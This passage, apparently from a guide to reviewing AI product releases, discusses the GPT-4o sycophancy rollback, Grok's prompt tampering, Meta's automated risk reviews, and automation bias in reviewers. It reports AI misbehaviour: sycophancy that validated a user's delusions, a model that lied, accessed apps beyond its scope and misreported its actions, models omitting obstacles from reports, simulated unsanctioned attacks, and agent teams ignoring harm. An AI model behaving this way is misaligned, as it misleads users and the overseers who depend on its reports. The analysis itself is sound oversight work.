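Giving every layer a veto protects people best against a defect that only one layer can detect, but it stops many sound products. Suppose each of the four layers wrongly objects to one sound product in ten, independently of the others. A sound product would then have a 0.9^4, or about 66%, chance of passing all four, so the company would hold back about a third of its sound products. Managers would press reviewers to object less, and the vetoes might eventually have no effect in practice.

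A committee vote can overrule the only reviewer who has found a serious defect. The lawyer, the tester, the user researcher and the ethics reviewer examine different things, so a company should expect a serious defect to draw one objection and three approvals. If the ethics reviewer objects, the other three would outvote her, although none of them has studied what she objects to.

An executive who hears from all the reviewers can give one well-supported objection more weight than three reports of no problems. But she may know little about testing, and her own performance targets may depend on the launch.

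Combining these methods avoids their worst problems. A few of the criteria, such as the one against a known breach of the law, cannot be waived. Reviewers in any layer can put a release on hold until the named executive lifts the hold. The committee still meets so that reviewers hear one another's findings, but it doesn't vote. Much still depends on the executive's judgement, and OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows how a lone objection can be overruled even without a formal vote.

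### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had done well in most of the company's checks, but withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It aimed to please users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

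The problem arose in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

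The update went through four kinds of checks before release. The last was an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of live users and compares the results.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some felt that it was slightly off |
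| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to go on to live users |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI then had to choose whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

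### Why the expert testers lost the argument

The expert testers, who were doing quality assurance, were the only reviewers who noticed anything, but they had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Employees gave a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Three of them said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a channel on the company's chat system to discuss this version's sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Neither account establishes how much of the warning reached the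 people who decided on the release.

The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not it is good for users. According to four employees, users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily, but people may also return to a model because it flatters them. The company counted the A/B result as independent support, although it mostly reflected what training had already rewarded.

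The testers also could not cite a criterion for blocking the release. Under the Model Spec, models were not supposed to be sycophantic, but no test before release measured whether they were. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Testers who found the update's behaviour odd had to persuade someone to block it, whereas a failed safety test could have blocked it automatically.

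Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. OpenAI could have tested their concern before deciding whether to launch. Somebody could have written 200 messages in which a user proposes a plainly bad plan, run the old and new versions on them, and counted how often each praised the plan. That would have taken a day or two. A company can't stop for every bad feeling, since experts feel uneasy about many products that turn out fine, but it could make it a rule to delay a release when two expert testers independently report the same concern, until somebody has tested it.

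Georgetown Law was still asking in July 2025 who had been accountable for authorising the release. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as formal grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or a tester's impression, and even if A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

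- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a version before launch
- add tests for sycophancy and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The company soon had tests for sycophancy. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users in early measurements on live traffic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, in which GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, two months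 after the launch, reduced unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65–80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update.

The evidence for the alpha phase is partial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but partners who try a model on their work may not resemble the people who talk to it about their personal problems.

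In September 2026, OpenAI acted on the promise to block launches by cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its own actions properly (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The news broke the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company could have announced the model (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

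This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed measurements, whereas the GPT-4o update passed them and only people objected. OpenAI has promised to hold back a model with good scores if its testers dislike it, which would have changed the outcome in April 2025, but it has not publicly described a case in which it did so.

Outsiders also can't tell how serious a fault must be to stop a release. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models OpenAI released in November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The later fault may have been milder, and OpenAI disclosed it, as it had promised to do with known limitations. But without a published criterion, outsiders can't check that the company applied the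 same standard in both decisions.

A company's own blocking tests can also miss things. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it, and reports that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites this finding and argues that no private company should make release decisions alone, because each one loses customers by waiting and its rivals may not wait. His argument concerns models that could do great damage. The provider of a hiring assistant hardly needs a government's permission for each release, but it can also lose customers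 by waiting and so has a reason to release too early.

OpenAI's commercial incentives also remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Watching the product after release

OpenAI caught the problem with the update quickly because a huge number of people used it and the most vocal of them complained. The hiring assistant's provider can't rely on complaints, because applicants rarely find out that the assistant has misread something.

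Monitoring also mainly finds the problems people look for. Before the update, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March 2025, when the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were delighted, so a complaints form would not have caught the problem. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into it.

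After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Some mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk. A random sample of 1,000 users would on average contain fewer than one such person, so detecting rare harms requires either a very large sample or a well-targeted one.

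The provider can do the same arithmetic. For example, the assistant might misread the diploma in one of every 200 applications, while a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen applications a week.

chance of finding at least one error in a week = 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

If all the errors occur among people with foreign diplomas, who send one application in 20, the error rate in that group is 10%. Reviewing 30 of their applications would then give a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9^30). A sensible reviewer would spend part of her time on groups where she expects errors and the rest on a random sample, since she may be wrong about where to look.

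Applicants who complain will do so to the retailer, so the contract should require the retailer to pass complaints within a few days to the people at the provider who can act on them. Someone there should read each complaint in full and look for similar cases, because for one person who complains about a *technikum* diploma, 50 others may have had the same problem and said nothing.

Staff also need to agree on how serious a fault is before they are arguing about one. The levels in this table are illustrative:

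| Level | Example | First action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Rejections go out without a recruiter, or one applicant sees another's health details | Switch the feature off within an hour | Whoever is on duty |
| Serious | Polish applications drop several places after an update | Restore the previous version the same day | Incident manager |
| Minor | A reason cites the wrong page of a CV | Repair it in the next release | Product manager |

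The level should depend on the harm to each person, the number of people and whether anyone can undo it. How loudly a customer complains is a poor guide. The power to stop a feature should also sit lower in the company than the power to start it again, since an hour without rankings costs the retailer little. (Some incidents also require a report to an authority.)

**Rollback**, or restoring an earlier version, works only if that version was sound. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman later wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. One update may not have been the only cause of the problem. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*,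 ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o had learned in large part from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Engineers should therefore test the earlier version for the new fault before they restore it.

Restoring the software doesn't undo the effects the fault has already had. The retailer receives about 1,150 applications a week, so a fault that lasts three weeks affects some 3,450. The provider should rank these applications again with the sound version, identify the applicants whose place changed, and ask recruiters to review them before the vacancies close. Some releases can't be rolled back. When OpenAI delayed a model that anyone would be able to download, The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quoted Altman's reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled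 back". Companies therefore need stricter criteria for such releases.

After the repair, testers add the incident to the regression set, as they do with successful red-team attacks, and the product manager asks whether a requirement was missing. OpenAI tests new models against methods that got past its safeguards in earlier rounds of testing, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate section on hallucinations in cases that users flagged. Someone should also ask which layer of review could have detected the fault before release. If none could, the review still has a gap after the product is repaired.

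### Small changes after launch

A one-sentence edit can also change a product between releases. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok then began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else.

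In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had bypassed it. xAI restored the earlier prompt and announced three measures. It would publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and, as IT-Online reports, set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

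This is xAI's own account, and the company did not say who made the change or what happened to them. According to The Decoder, xAI gave a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier change to the prompt. In May, one person could apparently still change what Grok told the public. A written rule that changes need review is therefore not enough, and the software has to block each change until a second person has approved it. Publishing the prompts is also useful, but outsiders can find a bad change only after it has gone live.

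The GPT-4o case suggests why companies leave such a gap open. OpenAI's engineers needed to change a system prompt late on a Sunday, and a week-long process would have prolonged the harm. The hiring assistant's provider could allow emergency changes with one colleague's approval, provided the full test set runs the next morning and the change expires after three days unless the normal reviewers accept it.

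Ordinary changes need review in proportion to their effect. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, a colleague's approval and an automatic run of the regression tests are enough. If she adds "prefer applicants who can start immediately", she has changed a ranking criterion, so the change should go back to the ethics reviewer and the lawyer, even though it is short.

### A release record for the hiring assistant

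The record below is for version 12 of the assistant. The figures are illustrative. Each reviewer signs only for her own question.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Request | Release version 12 for all vacancies on Monday 8 March 2027 |
| Decision-maker | Chief operating officer |
| Blocking criteria | The product meets all but one. 97 of 100 translated pairs land within five places, with an average gap of 0.6 places. It reads 91% of photographed CVs correctly, and the minimum is 95% |
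| User tailoring | Release. Recruiters in both countries have their short lists by noon |
| Quality assurance | Release, except for photographed CVs. Two expert testers found the reasons for Polish applicants "thin" |
| Ethical review | Hold. Reasons average 17 words for English applications and 9 for Polish ones, and recruiters may take a short reason for a weak applicant |
| Legal compliance | No law found that sets the length of a reason. Equality law could apply if short reasons cost people interviews |
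| Extra test, 8–9 March | Recruiters would invite 116 of 200 qualified applicants with long reasons and 92 of 200 with short ones |
| Decision, 10 March | Release for vacancies where all applications are in one language. Vacancies with both languages stay on version 11 |
| Exception | Photographed CVs go to a recruiter without a rank. Expires on 30 April, when all vacancies return to version 11 unless the executive decides again |
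| Condition | Recruiters open photographed CVs first. The provider checks the logs every Friday |
| Dissent | Product manager: two versions will confuse customers, and 20 recruiters from one retailer are too few to justify this |
| Stop if | The average language gap reaches one place in any week, or a rejection goes out without a recruiter |

The people in three layers wanted to release most of the product on Monday, and those in one wanted to hold it. The executive, instead of going with the majority, asked the ethics reviewer and the product manager what result would change their minds. Both agreed that it mattered whether recruiters treated applicants differently because of the length of the reason. Neither knew whether they did, but the testers could find out in two days, so she delayed the release past Monday.

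Twenty recruiters each judged 20 qualified applicants, who were randomly assigned a long or a short reason. The recruiters would have invited 58% of applicants with long reasons and 46% of those with short ones. If the judgements were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 60. The ethics reviewer had been right about the harm, although the product had met every blocking criterion on language.

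She still didn't get everything she asked for. The executive saw no grounds for holding the product back in vacancies where everyone applies in Polish, because all the reasons there are short and nobody gains an advantage. Before she sent the other vacancies back to version 11, a tester checked that version 11's reasons were about equally long in both languages.

The ethics reviewer raised the condition on photographed CVs. People without a computer are more likely to photograph a paper CV, and a recruiter with 280 ranked applications may never read the 20 unranked ones. The product manager's objection stays in the record because he may turn out to be right about the customers. If the retailer's recruiters do mix up the two versions, the executive will have to decide again before April.

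The provider also adds a sixth requirement, that reasons for the same application differ by no more than three words on average between the two languages. The testers can measure this difference in minutes from the 100 translated pairs they already have.

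## Dividing review work between people and AI

Settling one objection to version 12 of the hiring assistant took 20 recruiters and two days. A company with thousands of submissions a year can't do that for each one, so it will be tempted to let AI models review the ones that look routine. But a model that reads only the team's description may not be able to tell whether a submission looks routine because the product is harmless or because the team described it badly.

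### Tasks for AI and tasks for people

AI is most useful for checks that reviewers would do more often if they had time. A reviewer may compare a team's questionnaire with its sales material only when she is suspicious, but a model can compare them for every submission and send her the ones that conflict. It can also check whether the technical file describes the version on sale, whether every safeguard has an owner, and whether several small submissions belong to one product. Testers can have it run thousands of test cases overnight and read the failures in the morning.

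A model can propose risks too. If a reviewer asks it for 40 ways the assistant could harm applicants, perhaps 25 will be obvious or silly, but she can cross those out in a few minutes, and one good suggestion makes the exercise worthwhile. She should write her own list first, because people rarely add to a list that already looks complete.

In most of these tasks, a mistake does little harm or somebody is likely to notice it. For example, a model that overlooks a missing page may delay the release by a day. But if it overlooks that a "document sorter" ranks people for jobs, thousands of applicants may be harmed without knowing it. Products are already sorted into risk tiers by how much harm an overlooked problem could do, and a company can use the same tiers to decide what to automate.

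The division of work also depends on whether anyone can check the answer. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds some privacy rules into the code its software uses to access users' data. A rule that the software must delete certain data after a set period is either met or not, and ordinary code can often enforce it without AI. Nobody can check in the same way whether a five-place gap between languages is acceptable.

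People should review new kinds of product, because neither the written rules nor past decisions cover them. A named person must also be accountable for each clearance, because a model can't be fined or dismissed. That person needs enough time and information to disagree with the model.

For the hiring assistant, the work might divide like this:

| Question | Cost of a miss | Can anyone check the answer? | Who does it |
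|---|---|---|---|
| Is the technical file complete and up to date? | Usually a short delay | Yes, against a list and the product | AI, with a compliance officer checking samples |
| Does the notice to applicants always appear? | A breach of the law | Yes, by applying | Software runs the test, a tester reads the failures |
| How could the assistant harm applicants? | A harm that nobody looks for | Only in part | An ethics reviewer, then AI to add to her list |
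| How large a gap between languages is acceptable? | Unequal treatment of thousands of people | No | The lawyer and ethics reviewer advise, the executive decides |
| May a retailer use the assistant to choose staff for redundancy? | People lose their jobs | No, and the use is new | People, from the start |

### Meta's automated risk review

Meta has tried to divide the work on a much larger scale. For years, people did nearly all of the company's privacy and "integrity" reviews, checking for dangers such as harm to minors and the spread of falsehoods. Reviewers had to approve a new feature before it went out to billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, described internal documents according to which the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

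Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing the risk areas and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself verifies that it has met them before launch. People can still review a project if it involves new risks or if the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default, and according to the documents, the team chooses whether to have it.

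Several current and former employees objected to the plan. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He thought automation could streamline reviews, but that quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more risk. An employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers' job was to provide a human view of how things could go wrong. By contrast, Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it.

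Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, none of which sounds low-risk. Users in the European Union may have more protection because, according to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about EU products and data.

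In June 2025, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, disputed NPR's account in a public conversation reported in *Meta's risk evolution* (2025) by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules people have written in advance, for instance on deleting data. Anything the automated review flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

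The two accounts agree on most of the mechanics but differ on who notices that a case is new. In Sherman's version the system passes such a case on, while in the documents the product team decides whether to ask for human review. A team that hasn't recognised a risk won't ask, and the system can only work with what the team wrote in the questionnaire, so both versions depend heavily on honest and well-informed answers.

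*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), from the advocacy group EPIC, raises a more basic objection. It argues that AI reproduces patterns and therefore cannot identify new risks, and that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve similar products. The first claim is too strong, because a model can easily name a harm that a busy team has overlooked. The second is harder to answer if a company trains its reviewer on old decisions, although Sherman described written rules instead. The same concern applies to human reviewers. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the chatbot standards that permitted romantic conversations with children, so agreement with past human reviewers would be a poor test of an automated one.

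In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cites a New York Times report that AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing later, while people would continue to review products with high or novel risks. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, told staff in a memo that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. It also reports that the affected teams seem to have handled Meta's duties under its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The settlement cost the company $5 billion and requires independent audits every other year until 2039.

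By March 2026 Meta was less reticent about AI. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), AI is "at its core". It fills in documents in advance, finds the legal requirements that apply, scans proposals and code for problems, and in most cases does the first pass, while experts double-check it and concentrate on new and serious cases. The aim is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti writes that the results are clear but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the automated reviews miss more than the old ones did. (Meta is also automating the moderation of users' posts, a different job. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI already did half of that work in June.)

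Some parts of Meta's design look sensible. Meta's *Privacy progress update* explains that senior experts decide cases the rules don't cover and their decisions become rules, so people don't have to settle the same question repeatedly. Meta also lists privacy as a core part of engineers' performance evaluations, which partly addresses Krieger's complaint about incentives. The pre-filled documents are more worrying. Researchers in Stanford's ethics review may have improved their projects partly because they had to write down the risks themselves, and a product manager who approves a finished page gets less of that benefit.

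### What human reviewers miss

Protti relies on experts to double-check the AI's first pass, but people who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, accepting its suggestions too readily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of this bias, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems the system failed to flag. The second is probably the greater danger in product review, because when an AI wrongly clears a product, no flag prompts the reviewer to look closer.

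*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

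Newer experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct answer in 38. Those 38 switches were about 7% of all assessments, but the rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher, because the AI was right in some of the 560. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

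People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with members of the general public. The rate of automation bias, measured as following wrong advice, was 9.0% at West Point and 3.9% among the public, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. The experiment did not test whether people overlooked what the AI had left out.

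None of these participants was reviewing a product. A radiologist looks at one image with a known answer, while a product reviewer may have days, can question the team and often has no correct answer to check against. The percentages don't apply to product review, but a reviewer who sees "no issues found" at the top of a submission will probably read the rest less critically. In the tissue experiment, people formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, and some still abandoned their own. Recording a first opinion at least shows how often the AI changed a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

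Fatigue is likely to add to the problem. Suppose a reviewer checks 25 AI clearances a day and 2% of them are wrong. On average, she will see one wrong clearance and 49 correct ones every two days, and by Thursday afternoon she may well be approving them without reading carefully. The company would do better to give her fewer checks and more time for each than to require her to sign every clearance. It can also add a few submissions with known faults, as it does for raters, and count how many she finds.

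*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for people to oversee the decisions of government software. Green finds that most research contradicts the policies' main assumption, that people can do this reliably. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system acceptable, and when the system fails, agencies and vendors can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

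His evidence comes from decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, and predates today's AI models. But a person who signs off on AI clearances one at a time is in much the same position. If the provider's executive approves an automated review because "a person checks every result", and nobody has measured what that person catches, the check may have made the decision to automate too easy.

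Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why a system is suitable at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using the system. He does not conclude that governments should leave decisions to software. A company could adopt his evidence requirement with a small test. Before automating any reviews, it could give its reviewers 50 old submissions with AI verdicts, ten of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong verdicts each reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects only three provides little protection against the AI's mistakes, even if the procedure requires human review.

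### How well AI models judge

If people are unreliable checkers, a company may consider having AI make the difficult judgements too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a weaker one. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly, after discussion, that one was clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts and 50% for random guessing.

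With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Most of the other models scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so a model that does well at other work isn't necessarily good at this.

The models' mistakes may matter more to a company than their scores. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in its prompt, despite instructions not to. An AI reviewer with the same bias might approve a product because its paperwork answers every question on the form.

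The 77% human figure also needs caution because it applies to pairs chosen because somebody had a firm opinion, and the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. *TASTE* is therefore some evidence against leaving open-ended judgements, such as whether a product is worth its risks, to AI, but it has little bearing on whether a model can find a missing page. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that tests rarely examine whether models can judge a research idea before anyone spends time on it. Product reviewers face the same kind of question at intake.

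A small pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) is closer to screening for rare dangers. An AI grader matched the author's safety-risk labels in 72.2% of cases but identified none of the 11 cases labelled as risky. A program that always gave the most common label would have scored 79.6%. One person wrote both the cases and the labels, so the pilot is weak evidence about AI graders in general. But it illustrates why a company needs to know what share of harmful submissions an AI reviewer catches, as well as how often it is right overall.

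Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

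The teams mostly sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict from one task how a team will do on another.

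Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often, and when they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as somebody else's job. Once the researchers took account of whether any agent had tested the system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the difference between single agents and teams disappeared. (The same behaviour explained less of the gap on the news task.)

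Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the project manager to write a safety specification and name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents built products rather than reviewing them. Still, a company that divides a submission among privacy, fairness and legal agents could run into the same problem. Each agent might review only its own part, and none might check whether the product as a whole ranks people for jobs. Giving one agent the whole submission and making one person responsible for the result is an easy precaution, but nobody has yet shown that a safety lead improves AI product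 review.

### Checking what the AI has cleared

Suppose an AI reviewer receives 1,000 submissions, clears 900 and sends the other 100 to people. If 2% of the clearances are wrong, 18 products go ahead that a careful reviewer would have stopped.

900 × 0.02 = 18

The AI is right about 98% of the products it clears, and from the outside the 18 look just like the other 882. To find out about them, somebody has to review a random sample of cleared products from scratch. If she checks n of the 900, each bad one has a chance of 1 − n/900 of escaping the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is roughly

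1 − (1 − n/900)^18

| Cleared products she checks | Wrong clearances she can expect in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 88% |
| 140 | About 3 | 95% |
| 300 | 6 | Over 99% |

A sample of 140 is enough to detect an error rate of 2%. Lightly checking the sample takes 350 hours, at two and a half hours each, compared with 2,250 hours for all 900, so the company keeps most of the saving.

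Measuring the error rate takes more work than noticing that there are errors. If she checks 100 products and finds two wrong clearances, the best estimate is 18 in total, but the true number could plausibly be from three to about 60. If she checks 300 and finds six, the range narrows to roughly nine to 36. If she checks 140 and finds none, there could still be as many as 17 wrong clearances.

These figures hold only if she recognises every bad clearance she checks. If automation bias makes her miss half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 140 falls from 95% to about 77%, and she would need to check about 280 to get back to 95%. So she shouldn't see the AI's verdicts, and her sample should include some submissions that the AI sent to people. Otherwise she will know that the AI cleared everything in it.

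The sample hardly has to grow with the company. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If AI cleared 90% of them and got 2% of those wrong (an assumption, since Meta has given no such figure), it would wrongly clear about 32 a month, or nearly 390 a year. A random check of about 145 clearances a month would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors, so cost is a weak reason for a company of that size not to check.

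A random sample is much less likely to catch one particular product. If one of the 18 is a hiring tool that its team described as a document sorter, a sample of 140 has only a 16% chance of including it. The provider should therefore send anything that affects jobs, health or children to a person, regardless of the AI's result. It should identify these products using facts that the team can't easily misrepresent, such as the customer's department or the data the software reads.

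When the reviewer finds a wrong clearance, she should work out why the AI missed it and search the rest of the 900 for the same cause. Perhaps the AI cleared every product whose team answered "no" to "does it make decisions about people?", and some teams answered "no" because they thought of a ranking as advice. If 60 of the cleared submissions have that answer but describe products that rank or score people, a person should review all 60, and the question needs new wording before the next thousand submissions arrive.

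## Auditing whether the layers work

A company can review a random sample of products from scratch to find out how often its AI wrongly clears one. It has just as much reason to check its human reviewers. The release record for version 12 of the hiring assistant contains a verdict from each of four layers. These four reviews protect applicants far better than one only if the reviewers overlook different things. A customer who reads the record may assume that level of protection even if the reviewers overlook the same things and the later approvals add very little.

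### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and the holes are the barrier's weaknesses. A hazard does harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Perneger (2005) explains in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the holes "open and close at random". With several slices they rarely line up, so a company could get strong protection from fairly weak layers.

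*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* divides the holes into two kinds. Active failures are errors or violations by the people who do the work. Latent failures originate earlier, in poor management decisions or flawed design. A tester who overlooks a misread diploma commits an active failure. The manager who gave her two days for a week's testing caused a latent one. He probably gave the lawyer and the ethics reviewer two days as well, which may have opened a hole in every slice.

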